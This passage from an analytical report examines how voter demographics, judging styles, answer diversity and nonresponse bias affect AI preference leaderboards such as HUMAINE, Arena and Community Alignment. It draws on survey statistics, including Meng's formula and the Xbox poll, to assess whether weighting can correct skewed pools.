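| 4 points | 1 place |

An average shift of 2.8 places is therefore not impressive by itself. HUMAINE's shrinkage should reduce such movements, but it can't remove them.

Comparing the three traits gives better evidence of whether the shifts are all noise. If they were, ethnic groups should have moved the ranking about as much as age groups did, or more, because some ethnic results rest on few votes. Khalaf and colleagues reused HUMAINE's votes on 15 of the models and counted 14,266 from the largest ethnic group but only 1,392 from the smallest. Yet the average shift for ethnicity was less than half the shift for age. This suggests that age matters, though the comparison is not exact because any stronger shrinkage on ethnicity would make its shifts smaller, including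 those caused by chance.

Magistral's results also suggest a real effect of age, because it did better with younger people in both countries, and the British and American voters were separate samples. However, it was probably one of the most extreme examples among 28 models, and extreme results tend to shrink with new data, so the direction of the effect is more believable than the exact fall from second to tenth.

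It's unclear whether politics matters more than ethnicity. In 2025 Prolific described disagreement between ethnic groups as moderate and disagreement between political groups as low. The 2026 paper puts politics slightly ahead, at 1.5 places to 1.3 for ethnicity, but the gap is so small that the order could easily reverse again.

Small samples are also a problem in volunteer data. Khalaf and colleagues found that Arena's language groups disagreed most about Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Opus 4, but the Chinese result came from five votes, the Russian from ten and the Polish from 17. HUMAINE's formula would have shrunk such differences heavily.

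### Weak for one person, visible in a ranking

By June 2026, HUMAINE covered 51 models and had collected 50,769 decisive votes, meaning votes for one model over the other, from 23,707 people. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE* ranked three newer Gemini models highest, followed by Claude Fable 5. It also reported that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain only about 1% of how people judge, yet that some models rank three to four places apart in the UK and the US.

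The 1% figure comes from an analysis of how engaged people were, measured by how much they wrote in optional comments. In a related test, Prolific sorted votes into styles of judging and found almost no link between style and demographics, about 0.05 on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). Neither result measures how often two groups choose different models.

In a separate analysis, Prolific correctly predicted 66% of people's choices between two models from features of the conversation, such as the length and quality of the answers. This is close to the 64% that PEBS achieved with PRISM's ratings. Adding information about the person barely helped, even when it included their past judgements. The third of choices that Prolific couldn't predict could reflect lasting differences in taste, or people who would answer differently on another day. To find out, Prolific plans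 to show people the same comparisons twice.

Other research also finds that demographics are poor predictors of individual judgments. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 people, who had judged texts for qualities such as politeness and offensiveness. The model predicted a person's labels much better when it received a number identifying that person, because it could learn their habits. Age, gender, race and education helped much less, and mainly for people whose combination of traits was unique and so identified them. These traits barely helped with people the model had never seen. The participants labelled texts rather than choosing between chatbots, but Prolific's result fits the same pattern.

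Yet a tendency that barely helps predict one person's vote can change the order of a leaderboard. Suppose Americans choose a model over its typical rival 51% of the time, while Britons choose it 49% of the time. Guessing a person's vote from their country would be right only 51% of the time, but the two-percentage-point gap in win rate equals about 14 Elo points. Where neighbouring models are four Elo points apart, that is enough to pass three of them.

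The share of the variation in votes that a trait explains can be calculated from the gap. With two groups of equal size and an overall split of 50–50, it is

share explained = (gap / 2)² / 0.25

| Preference in each country | Correct guesses from country alone | Variation in votes explained | Gap in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51% and 49% | 51% | 0.04% | 14 |
| 52% and 48% | 52% | 0.16% | 28 |
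| 55% and 45% | 55% | 1% | 70 |

Who votes can matter to a leaderboard even if it explains only 1% of the variation in votes. That corresponds to 70 Elo points, more than the 63 between first and tenth place in the sample ranking from LMArena. But a gap of several places between two countries does not mean that a particular American and a particular Briton will disagree. *Beyond Consensus*, a 2026 survey of research on disagreement between annotators, warns against this inference, known as the ecological fallacy.

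DeepSeek's models and the flagship of Alibaba's Qwen family did better in the US, while Claude Opus and OpenAI's chat models did better in the UK. Prolific thinks that Americans lean towards models with more substance and Britons towards models with more style. But the pattern covers only a few families of models, and differences in what people asked about could also explain it.

Chance could explain a two-point gap between a single model's British and American win shares. If half of the 50,769 votes came from each country, a typical model had about 1,000 contests in each, and the gap would have a standard error of about 2.2 points. Related models from the same company lean the same way, which is more convincing evidence of a real difference. Even a four-place difference between a model's British and American ranks is fairly small in a table of 51, since the model may be only two places from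 its overall rank in each country.

### Judging style as a rival explanation

Prolific argues that voters differ mainly in how they judge. It checked whether the four specific judgements in each vote agreed with the overall choice, and found three broad patterns among 48,864 decisive votes.

| Pattern | Share of votes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Sweep | About 42% | All the specific judgements favour the overall winner, with at most one tie |
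| Focus | About 41% | One or more judgements favour the winner and the rest are ties |
| Flip | About 17% | At least one judgement favours the losing model |

Within these patterns, it identified narrower styles, such as choosing the friendlier answer when the two did the task equally well. Among the most frequently compared pairs of models, a model's share of wins differed by 25 to 40 percentage points between styles, far more than between any demographic groups.

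This comparison is misleading because the styles are calculated from the votes they are supposed to explain. If model A is friendly and model B is accurate, someone who prefers A's tone ticks A for communication, a tie for the task and A overall, so the vote counts as a focus on style. Someone who prefers B's facts ticks B for the task and B overall, so the vote counts as a focus on accuracy. A will therefore win most of the style votes and B most of the accuracy votes, even if every voter would do the opposite tomorrow. Age doesn't have this problem because Prolific knows it before the person votes.

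Prolific acknowledges that a style describes a judgement but doesn't predict it, and that it can't recruit people by style. The evidence that individuals have consistent styles is somewhat better. Among 9,681 people with at least two comparisons, those who used a style once were on average 2.7 times as likely as chance to use it again, including with different models and topics. But some of this consistency could come from habits in filling in the form. Someone in a hurry who ticks the same model for every question will look like a consistent sweeper.

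A person's past behaviour helped predict whether they would call a tie, but not which model they would choose. Adding it raised the accuracy of tie predictions from 0.56 to between 0.65 and 0.70, on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So Prolific has better evidence for decisiveness than for any other personal trait, and decisiveness affects the number of ties more than which model wins.

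Prolific is now asking HUMAINE participants about their psychology, their attitudes to AI and how they make decisions. If answers given before voting can predict votes, the company could recruit or weight people by those traits, as it now does by age, and could sell this new kind of sample.

### Substance and flattery

Prolific tested the common suspicion that public votes reward long and flattering answers. It had an AI model score the conversations for qualities such as how well each answer met the user's goal, how long-winded it was, and how much it praised or agreed with the user without good reason. Wins by a more effective answer that was neither longer nor more flattering were 2.49 times as common as wins by a less effective answer that was longer or more flattering, with a margin of error from 2.39 to 2.60.

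More flattering answers were still slightly more likely to win. The table shows an answer's chance of winning when it is one standard deviation ahead of its rival on a given quality and the two are otherwise evenly matched. The last column adjusts for each model's overall strength.

| Quality | All votes pooled | After accounting for model strength |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting the user's goal | 60% | 56% |
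| Flattery | 57% | 53% |
| Length | 48% | 49% |

More than half of the apparent reward for flattery disappears in the last column. The drop from 57% to 53% suggests that the models with higher flattery scores were also stronger on average. Prolific attributes the drop to weak models that happen to flatter, but that explanation fits the drop poorly, because weak models lose more often and would make flattery look less successful in the pooled votes. Under either explanation, a reward model trained on the pooled votes could learn to overestimate how much flattery affects people's choices.

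The result for length differs from Showdown's, where much longer answers usually won. HUMAINE's participants had to read several long answers from two models at once, which may have made them less patient. The scoring model may also have classified length as padding and credited useful detail under a different heading.

These results depend heavily on the AI scorer. In the 2026 paper, Prolific instructed the scorer to judge whether a conversation met its goal by looking for signs such as the user openly saying that it had failed. If the later analysis used similar instructions, the "substance" scores partly reflected whether the user was pleased, and a pleased user would be likely to vote for that model. Outside researchers can't rescore the answers because Prolific doesn't release the conversations, a policy it says is meant to stop developers from tuning their models to the leaderboard.

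Removing the effects of flattery, length and unfounded confidence hardly changed the order of the models. The adjusted ranking correlated at 0.99 with the ordinary one, although Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from fifth to tenth. But wins based on surface qualities may become more important as the leading models become harder to tell apart. Between mid-2025 and 2026, the share of contests that Prolific classed as decided by such qualities rose from 6.6% to nearly 9%.

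## Community Alignment: why a diverse pool also needs diverse answers to choose from

PRISM and HUMAINE broadened the group of people who vote, but their participants still chose between answers that chatbots gave by default. Researchers at Meta also changed the answers when they built Community Alignment, a 2025 preference dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) argue in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* that most chatbots answer everyday questions from much the same set of values. If so, people with very different values may vote the same way, because the answers they see don't differ on the points they disagree about.

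### A survey of 15,000 people

The study began with a survey that is separate from the dataset. The polling company YouGov recruited 3,000 adults in each of the five countries and matched each sample to the national population on age, gender, education, region and, in the US, race.

Zhang and colleagues chose 60 everyday prompts, such as "Help me talk to my mom" and a request for productivity tips. For each prompt they prepared four short answers with Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta. One was the model's default answer, and the other three came from the two ends and the middle of a scale of values. Each participant saw 20 of the prompts, usually in their country's main language, and picked a favourite answer to each.

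For 70% of the prompts, the scale was one of two that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values, such as reason and individual choice. The second runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, such as tolerance and a say in public decisions.

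A participant scored 1 for choosing a secular-rational or self-expression answer, 0.5 for a middle answer and 0 for a traditional or survival answer. Averaging these scores gave each person a position on each scale. In every country most people were near the middle, but many were well to one side or the other. Results were similar across the five countries, perhaps because the prompts were not political. For prompts like these, recruiting in more countries may add less variety than recruiting different kinds of people within each one.

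### Comparing people with 21 models

Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 models and had GPT-4o judge where each answer fell on the scale. On answers the researchers had already labelled, GPT-4o agreed with them 80% to 91% of the time, depending on the language and the scale.

In English, almost all the models' scores were on the secular-rational and self-expression side. Only 41% of people scored at least as high as the lowest model score on each of the two scales. The models leaned the same way in French, Italian and Portuguese, though less strongly, and some gave more traditional and survival-oriented answers in Hindi.

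Participants chose the default Llama answer 61% of the time in the US, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India, compared with the 25% expected from random choice. The 41% should therefore not be read as the share of people who like what chatbots write. Zhang and colleagues left these choices out of their main analysis because the default answer usually gave people a second secular-rational or self-expression option. Excluding them is a sensible way to measure values, but it also removes evidence that many people were happy with the default. With those choices included, people's scores moved towards self-expression, although many in every country remained on the survival side.

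Leaving out the default also means that each person's score rests on very few choices. If the prompts were split evenly between the two scales, each participant saw about seven per scale, and the average American had about three left after the exclusion. If people picked at random among the three remaining answers, and the lowest model scores were at the midpoint of each scale, about 40% of people would still score at or above the midpoint on both. The 41% figure is therefore weak evidence that people have lasting differences in values. The evidence that models lean one way is stronger, because each model answered all the prompts 20 times and nearly all the models leaned in the same direction.

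### Why votes between similar answers look alike

Zhang and colleagues give the example of someone who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like an answer that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If the model writes only secular answers, users' votes won't show this difference.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose that r is how religious an answer is, from 0 to 1, and w is how warm it is. On the Bradley–Terry scale, the advantage of answer A over answer B is

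advantage = v × (r_A − r_B) + (w_A − w_B)

where v is 2 for religious users and −2 for secular users. Everyone likes warmth equally, and A is warmer by 0.4.

| The two answers | r_A − r_B | Religious users who choose A | Secular users who choose A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both secular | 0 | 60% | 60% |
| Both secular, but A mentions prayer in passing | 0.02 | 61% | 59% |
| A religious, B secular | 1 | 92% | 17% |

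In the first row, the two groups have opposite values but vote identically, so neither more votes nor a better mix of voters would tell them apart. In the second row, a researcher would need about 5,000 votes from each group to distinguish the gap from chance. In the third row, a dozen votes from each would be plenty, but the researcher would have to record who cast them, because an ordinary reward model would average the two groups.

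This makes it harder to interpret agreement between groups in other datasets. When young and old voters favour the same model, the two groups may have the same tastes, or the models may have written similar answers. In HUMAINE, knowing a voter's background barely helped Prolific predict their choices, and similar answers could be part of the reason.

### How to make the answers differ

Researchers usually produce the answers for a comparison by running one or more models several times, with some randomness in the choice of words, controlled by a setting called temperature. Each run is independent, so writing one secular answer doesn't make a model less likely to write another.

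With this method, a set of four answers included at least one traditional answer only 15% of the time, averaged across the models, and at least one survival answer 30% of the time. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because a model can express the same values in different words.

If a model writes a traditional answer with probability p, the chance of getting at least one in n independent tries is

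1 − (1 − p)^n

If four answers have a 15% chance of including a traditional one, each answer has about a 4% chance of being traditional. At that rate, it would take 23 answers to have a 60% chance of including a traditional one, and few voters would read that many. It would take even more if the traditional answers were concentrated on a few prompts.

Zhang and colleagues propose negatively correlated sampling, in which having one kind of answer in the set makes another of the same kind less likely. Their version needs only a change of instructions:

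1. The researcher gives a model the user's prompt and asks for four responses "that represent diverse values", each starting with a marker.
2. The model writes the first answer.
3. It writes each later answer with the earlier ones already in its context, which makes it less likely to repeat them.
4. A program splits the text at the markers, and the voter sees four separate answers.

The share of sets with a traditional answer rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival answer from 30% to 53%, even though the instruction doesn't mention religion, security or any other particular value.

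GPT-4o's replies to "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?" show the difference. Four independent runs all produced some version of "Of course! What's on your mind?" With negatively correlated sampling, one answer offered to talk through the task, another suggested working on it for just five minutes, and another said that life isn't all about productivity. A person's choice among these answers tells us something about what they want from a chatbot.

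### What a model learns from each set of answers

The next experiment tested whether more varied answers help a model learn people's values. Zhang and colleagues paired PRISM's opening prompts, 5,463 for training and 608 for testing, with three sets of answers. Two sets came from Llama 3.3 70B, one sampled independently and the other with negatively correlated sampling. The third set was PRISM's original answers from 21 models.

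GPT-4o then simulated a voter who cares about a single value, such as tradition, and always chooses the answer that best matches it. The researchers trained Llama models on these choices. Finally, GPT-4o compared each trained model's answers with those the same model gave before training. A win rate of 50% means training had no effect on that value.

The table gives the win rates for the smaller of two Llama models. The researchers first trained it to imitate the chosen answers, then used reinforcement learning, in which GPT-4o rewarded new answers that matched the value better than answers in the dataset did. The standard errors are about one percentage point or less.

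| Value to learn | Independent answers, one model | Independent answers, 21 models | Negatively correlated answers, one model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 52% | 50% | 64% |
| Traditional | 51% | 58% | 83% |
| Self-expression | 57% | 54% | 88% |
| Survival | 49% | 65% | 80% |

Zhang and colleagues also tried training the model by imitation alone, training it directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers, and showing it ten chosen answers in its instructions. Negatively correlated sampling nearly always did best. One exception was the smaller model when it had only ten examples of survival values. It won 43% of the time with negatively correlated answers and 49% with answers from the 21 models.

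The researchers say the standard methods fail to learn these values. That is a little too strong, because 58% and 65% are well above chance. Using 21 models helps with traditional and survival values, but much less than asking one model for varied answers.

The first and last columns give the fairest comparison, because the same model answered the same prompts and only the sampling method differed. PRISM's original answers were also much shorter, which could have affected the middle column.

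GPT-4o, not people, cast the votes in this experiment. It was far more consistent than a person would be, so training on real votes would probably produce smaller gains. It also made mistakes, agreeing with the researchers' own labels 86% of the time on the traditional scale and 78% on the survival scale. But because GPT-4o also marked the results, a model could have learned its preferences even where they were mistaken. With independent answers, models mostly learned little of these preferences. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they have better evidence for this failure than for the benefits of their own method, which they tested on only two scales of values.

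### Who labelled the dataset

The people who labelled Community Alignment were hired by a data-labelling company, not sampled like the survey respondents. The company paid them between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on their country and education. They all needed some English, even in Brazil and Italy, to read the instructions and explain their choices.

Zhang and colleagues wanted the group to resemble each country's users of generative AI in age, gender and education, and its general population in ethnicity. The company usually invited the right mix of people, but many didn't take part. People over 55 often struggled with the software and needed help by video call. The first round of labelling, in spring 2025, produced a skewed sample, so the researchers ran a second round that autumn to find more people from the missing groups.

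The final group was still skewed. In India, 74% of the labellers were under 35 and 69% were men. In every country, about three-quarters or more had completed a course after secondary school.

The researchers also selected a balanced subset of 2,215 people. Its makeup is within five percentage points of the targets for age, gender and ethnicity, except that the share of people over 55 in France and Italy is up to ten points off. They had to give up on balancing education and did not try to balance politics. The age targets describe AI users rather than all adults, which is presumably why two-thirds of the balanced Indian group is under 35.

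Zhang and colleagues warn against treating even this subset as fully representative. *PRISM-X*, however, describes the whole dataset as coming from "representative samples across five countries", which is true of the survey but not of the dataset.

### Shared prompts and written reasons

Labellers first judged answers to ready-made prompts and then started their own conversations, which lasted two to four turns. On the first turn of each conversation, they chose among three negatively correlated answers and one default answer. On later turns, all four answers were negatively correlated.

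In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged the answers to each of 2,582 ready-made prompts. When people see the same four answers to the same prompt and choose differently, differences between prompts can't explain their choices, as they could in Showdown's comparison of professions. PRISM has only 40 cases of such overlap.

The ready-made prompts leave out politics, physical and mental health, and human rights, because the researchers told the model that wrote them to avoid these subjects. Labellers could raise them in their own conversations, but usually only one person judged those answers. The dataset is therefore least able to show how people judge the same answers differently on some of the most divisive subjects.

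Labellers gave written reasons for 44% of their choices. They made a median of 67 comparisons each, compared with 19 for PRISM's participants. This difference matters for research on individual tastes. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) used 200 of the English-speaking labellers, who had a median of 225 pairs of answers each. In PRISM, it had a median of only 15 pairs per person for testing its predictions, so a failure to find individual differences there could be due to a lack of data.

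Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English. But all the answers come from Llama 3.3 70B, so the dataset can't be used to rank different companies' models.

### What the votes reveal

In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) distinguish the preferences a dataset can measure from those its voters express. They used software to find recurring differences between pairs of answers, then checked which differences were associated with an answer winning.

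PRISM and Community Alignment gave people the same instructions for starting conversations about their values, but the models' answers varied in different ways. PRISM's answers differed mainly in style, tone and whether the model refused. Community Alignment's differed more in content, such as whether they recommended luxury or budget options. This supports the case for negatively correlated sampling, although Smitha Milli worked on both studies.

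Variety also created a new problem. Answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues concluded that the environmental advice was mostly irrelevant to the question. Someone who asks for a restaurant may reject a paragraph about carbon emissions whatever they think about climate change. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because most labellers who stated a political position placed themselves in the centre or on the left. A reward model trained on such votes could learn to mark down environmental advice even when a user wants it.

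Labellers divided most over whether answers used lists or paragraphs, which has little to do with values. Most preferred lists, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. Labellers also differed over answers that offered cultural or spiritual reflections instead of practical details. The published estimates imply that about 11% favoured the reflections. Adapting predictions to each person's taste for lists or paragraphs improved them by at most 1.1 points, on a measure where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

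The researchers checked their software against the written reasons, which it had not used. About 60% of the reasons matched at least one difference the software had found between the answers, compared with 33% when the differences were chosen at random from those it had not found in that pair.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), another study from Meta, looked at whether voters reward answers that agree with them. It used an AI model to score how agreeable each answer was. In Chatbot Arena, voters preferred the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of pairs and the less agreeable one in 19.8%, a gap of 8.6 points. In Community Alignment the gap was only 1.5 points. When a user made a moral claim that the scoring model judged to be wrong, Arena's voters favoured the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while Community Alignment's labellers favoured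 the less agreeable one by 2.3 points.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues, some of whom also built Community Alignment, suggest that representative pools and more diverse answers may help capture people's dislike of misplaced agreement. But their comparison of Community Alignment with Arena can't separate the effect of who voted from the effect of the answers they were shown. Arena's pairs usually come from two different models, so the more agreeable answer may also have come from the better model. In Community Alignment, one model wrote both answers, and they were equally agreeable in 70% of pairs, compared with 52% in Arena.

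These ties account for only part of the difference in the gaps. Among pairs where one answer was more agreeable, the more agreeable answer won 59% of the time in Arena and 52% in Community Alignment. The rest of the difference could come from the voters, their instructions or the subjects they discussed. Showing Arena's voters and Community Alignment's labellers the same answers would help separate these explanations.

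## Whether size or weighting can correct a volunteer vote

Arena has tens of millions of votes, while HUMAINE had about 50,000 decisive votes by June 2026. Survey researchers have tested whether a large sample or weighting can make up for unrepresentative respondents. They studied surveys on elections and vaccination, where official figures later showed how far off they were.

### What size can't correct

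Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for the error of a sample average, whether or not the sample is random:

error = correlation × √((1 − f) / f) × spread

Here f is the share of the target population that takes part. The spread is the standard deviation of people's answers, which is 0.5 if they split evenly between two models. The correlation is between taking part and the answer, and it is positive if people who prefer model A are more likely to vote than those who prefer model B.

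The formula follows from algebra and assumes nothing about how people came to take part. Give each person in the population a number R, which is 1 if they take part and 0 if they don't, and a number G, which is 1 if they prefer A and 0 if they prefer B. A's share of the votes is the average of R × G divided by the average of R. Subtracting A's true share, the average of G, gives

error = (average of R × G − average of R × average of G) / average of R

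The numerator is the covariance of R and G, which equals their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations. The average of R is f, and its standard deviation is √(f(1 − f)). Dividing this standard deviation by f gives the middle term of Meng's formula.

Suppose that a billion people use chatbots, that they split evenly between A and B, and that a million of them vote in an arena. Suppose also that the correlation is 0.005, about the size that Meng estimated for Trump supporters in a large 2016 election survey, although they were less likely to answer, not more. Then f is 0.001 and

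error = 0.005 × √(0.999 / 0.001) × 0.5 ≈ 0.079

The arena would show A winning 58% of votes, a lead of about 55 Elo points, even though users as a whole have no preference. A random sample of 40 people would typically be off by about the same amount, because its standard error is 0.5 / √40, or 7.9 percentage points.

These figures are only an illustration. Nobody knows the correlation for Arena, and it can't be estimated from the votes because the data include only people who took part.

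A correlation of 0.005 is fairly large for such a small f. When one person in a thousand votes and opinion is evenly split, the correlation can't exceed about 0.032. In the example, 1.16 of every thousand people who prefer A vote, compared with 0.84 of every thousand who prefer B, so A's supporters are 38% more likely to vote. That skew is substantial but believable for a site that mostly reaches people who follow AI news.

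If A's supporters stay 38% more likely to vote, attracting more voters changes only the apparent precision.

| Voters, out of a billion users | Usual 95% margin of error | Actual error |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | ±1 point | 8 points |
| 1 million | ±0.1 points | 8 points |
| 100 million | ±0.01 points | 8 points |

Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." A larger pool does help if it brings in the kinds of people who had stayed away, and the error disappears if everyone votes. But size alone does little to reduce the error until the pool is enormous. With a correlation of 0.05, an estimate from half of all eligible American voters, about 115 million people, would be no more accurate than one from a random sample of 400.

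The example simplifies Arena by giving each person one vote on one question. In reality, visitors judge answers to different prompts, and some vote far more than others. Fradkin and colleagues write that Arena's data depend on people's decisions "both to use Arena and to vote", so skew can also enter at either step.

### The vaccine surveys of 2021

In early 2021, several organisations asked American adults whether they had had a COVID-19 vaccine. *Unrepresentative Big Surveys Significantly Overestimate US Vaccine Uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three of these online surveys with official counts of first doses.

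| Survey | Responses | Overestimate by mid-May 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Carnegie Mellon University and Facebook | About 250,000 a week | 17 points |
| US Census Bureau | About 75,000 per round | 14 points |
| Axios and Ipsos | About 1,000 per round | 4 points |

In April, the Facebook survey's estimate was no more accurate than one from a random sample of ten people. The smallest survey did best because Ipsos had recruited its panel from randomly drawn home addresses and given tablets and internet access to people who had none. Being small was not an advantage in itself, and two of three other small or medium-sized surveys also missed the official figure.

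All three teams weighted their results. The Facebook survey weighted by age and gender but not by education or ethnicity. Even after weighting, people with no more than a high-school education made up 21% of its sample, compared with 39% of adults. The Census Bureau also weighted by education and ethnicity, so its sample matched the population on both, but its estimate was still 14 points too high.

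To separate the effect of recruitment from that of weighting, Bradley and colleagues took one round of the Ipsos survey and weighted it only by age and gender. Its overestimate rose from 1 point to 2. The Facebook survey was 11 points too high at the time, so most of the difference between the two surveys came from who had answered. They suspect that politics and rural residence contributed, because both are linked to vaccination and neither large survey was weighted by them.

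The statisticians who ran the Facebook survey accepted that it overestimated vaccination but disputed the conclusion. Reinhart and Tibshirani (2021), in *Big data, big problems*, argue that they designed it to detect changes and compare places, which it can do if the bias stays much the same. By the summer of 2021, a random sample would have needed 15,000 to 20,000 people to rank the states by vaccination rate as accurately as their survey did. They add that some of the error could come from people answering wrongly, which Meng's formula can't distinguish from skewed participation. Bradley and colleagues had a good reply on changes over time, which was that the overestimate grew during the spring, so the survey also exaggerated how fast vaccination was rising.

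This defence doesn't work for a leaderboard, even though a leaderboard is a ranking. A survey can overestimate vaccination by 16 points in every state and still put the states in the right order. In votes between two models, any share that one gains, the other loses, so if a crowd's tastes distort the result, they change the gap between the models. The order stays correct only if the true gap is large enough or the distortion favours the model that is already ahead.

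Arena's bias is also likely to change over time. Chen and colleagues describe its voters as "a large and changing public", and the share of English has fallen considerably since 2024. Election polls have had a similar problem. During the 2012 US presidential campaign, many polls showed large swings around the first debate. Gelman, Goel and colleagues found in *The Mythical Swing Voter* that campaign events changed who answered the polls more than how people intended to vote.

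### The Xbox poll

The best case for weighting comes from the 2012 US presidential election. *Forecasting Elections with Non-Representative Polls*, by Wang, Rothschild and colleagues, describes a daily poll on Microsoft's Xbox gaming platform in the 45 days before the election. In total, 345,858 people answered at least once. Men made up 93% of them but 47% of the electorate, and people aged 18 to 29 made up 65%, compared with 19% of the electorate. The raw answers pointed to a landslide for Mitt Romney. The adjusted estimate for the day before the election was within 0.6 percentage points of the result, in which Barack Obama won 52% of the two-party vote.

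The researchers used multilevel regression and post-stratification, usually shortened to MRP. Ordinary post-stratification calculates a result for each group directly, which works for a few large groups. Wang and colleagues wanted to account for eight traits at once: sex, race, age, education, state, party, ideology and vote in 2008. These traits have 176,256 possible combinations, or cells, so there were only about two respondents per cell on average. MRP deals with this as follows:

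1. A regression estimates how each trait affects the answer. It starts from a baseline and adds or subtracts an amount for being a woman, being over 65, living in Ohio and so on.
2. The researchers use these amounts to predict support in every cell, including cells with no respondents.
3. They average the predictions, counting each cell by the number of people it contains in the target population.

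"Multilevel" means the regression pulls the estimated effects of small groups towards zero, as HUMAINE's formula does. The prediction for older female Democrats in Ohio can therefore draw on the answers of older people, women, Democrats and Ohioans, even if nobody in the poll was all four. Women over 65 must have been a tiny part of the Xbox sample, yet the adjusted poll put Obama's support among them at 49.5%, one point above the exit poll.

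The success depended largely on the choice of traits. In a later chapter, the same researchers say that party and past vote were important because they predict people's votes so well (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, in *High-Frequency Polling with Non-Representative Data*). They also tried raking, a simpler method that adjusts people's weights until the total for each trait matches the population. Raking removed the false Romney landslide but left Obama's support somewhat too high. *Making Online Polls More Accurate* (2025) also reports that the choice of traits matters more than the choice of model.

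MRP can correct a skewed pool if three conditions hold:

- The pool records the traits that affect both taking part and the answer.
- Researchers know how many people in the target population have each combination of those traits. Wang and colleagues used exit polls of 101,638 voters from 2008, because the usual government survey doesn't ask about party.
- Within each cell, people who take part have the same preferences, on average, as people who don't.

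The last condition is the hardest to meet. For the Xbox poll to work, respondents in each group had to favour Obama about as often as people in the same group who had never owned an Xbox. One such group was 25-year-old white men in Ohio who had a degree, called themselves moderate Democrats and had voted for Obama in 2008. *Post-stratified importance sampling* (2026) calls this assumption "non-testable". A pool contains no answers from the people who stayed away, so its own data can't show whether they would have answered differently.

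### Reasons for taking part that nobody recorded

*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) describes two ways this last condition can fail. An unrecorded trait may affect both whether people take part and how they answer. For example, people who distrust institutions may avoid pollsters and be more likely to support Trump. Or the answer itself may affect whether people respond, if supporting Trump makes them less willing to talk to a pollster.

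Both could happen in an arena. Enthusiasm for AI may draw people to the site and also shape which answers they like. And if people vote more often when they see an answer they like, their preference itself affects whether it enters the data.

Weighting can even make the error worse. Bailey (2018), in *Designing Surveys to Account for Endogenous Non-Response*, gives the example of a poll that should include ten young white working-class men but reaches only five, so the pollster counts each of them twice. If the five answered because they are unusually interested in politics, and that interest affects their views, the poll gives double weight to people who don't represent their group.

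An invented example shows the same thing for AI preferences. Half of the target population is over 50, but only 20% of the pool is. The younger voters are typical of people their age, but the older voters are technology enthusiasts whose tastes differ from those of most older people.

| Age | Share of population | Share of pool | True preference for A | Preference for A in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
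| 50 and under | 50% | 80% | 60% | 60% |
| Over 50 | 50% | 20% | 40% | 80% |

A's true share is 50%. The raw votes give 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 80% = 64%. Weighting by age gives 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 80% = 70%, which is further from the truth, even though the weighted pool matches the population's ages.

Recent US elections show how large such errors can be, even in a survey designed to be representative. In 2024, the Cooperative Election Study interviewed 60,000 people from the online panel of YouGov, the company that also ran the survey behind Community Alignment, and matched them to US adults on traits such as gender and race. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, checked the matched sample before any weighting. Among people whose votes were confirmed by election records, its estimates of Trump's share in each state were typically off by about 12 points. Using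 all respondents, Chooi calculated that each state's sample was only as accurate as a random sample of between 12 and 22 people, although the Texas sample, for example, contained 4,222.

Metrick and Wang (2026), in *Correcting for Differential Nonresponse Using Past Election Data*, applied MRP to confirmed voters in the same study. They used age, gender, race, education and each area's past vote, but not the respondents' own party or past vote. Their congressional district estimates of the Republican share were 16 to 18 points too low on average in both 2020 and 2024. Their population figures were also cruder than the Xbox team's, which may account for some of the error. Still, the contrast is a warning that MRP can fail badly when the available traits don't capture why people take part.

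Metrick and Wang knew the true results for 2020, so they could work out what correction would have fixed the 2020 estimates. Applying it to 2024 removed much of the error and left the 2024 estimates only 1.6 points too low on average. An arena has no equivalent of a past election result, so it can't learn a correction this way.

Bailey suggests encouraging randomly chosen people to take part. In 2022, pollsters for the *New York Times* and Siena offered $30 to randomly chosen adults in Wisconsin if they answered a survey. Because such offers are random, people who get one should hold the same opinions, on average, as people who don't. If the respondents in the two groups give different answers, willingness to take part must be linked to opinion, and a statistical model can estimate how strongly. When Bailey applied a method of this kind to a 2019 survey, estimated support for Trump in the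 Midwest was 10 points higher than with ordinary weighting. There was no official figure to check this estimate against, and the method goes wrong if the encouragement works better on people with one opinion than on those with another.

An arena could try this easily by reminding a random half of its visitors to vote. If some models won more often among the visitors who saw the reminder, the arena's operators would know that its usual voters differ from its other visitors. But they would learn nothing about people who never visit. A reminder would probably be safer than a prize, since prizes in the Basque arena attracted people who voted carelessly.

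### Which pools could researchers weight?

The pools differ greatly in what they record about their voters. They also leave out different people, whom no weighting can bring back.

| Pool | Traits available for weighting | People who are missing |
|---|---|---|
| Arena | Language of the prompt | People who don't hear of the site or don't care to vote |
| compar:IA | Language of the prompt | Many people with weak digital skills |
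| SEAL Showdown | Age, country, education, profession | People who wouldn't sign up for AI training work |
| PRISM | Age, gender, ethnicity, education, religion, familiarity with AI | People who never join Prolific, or don't speak fluent English |
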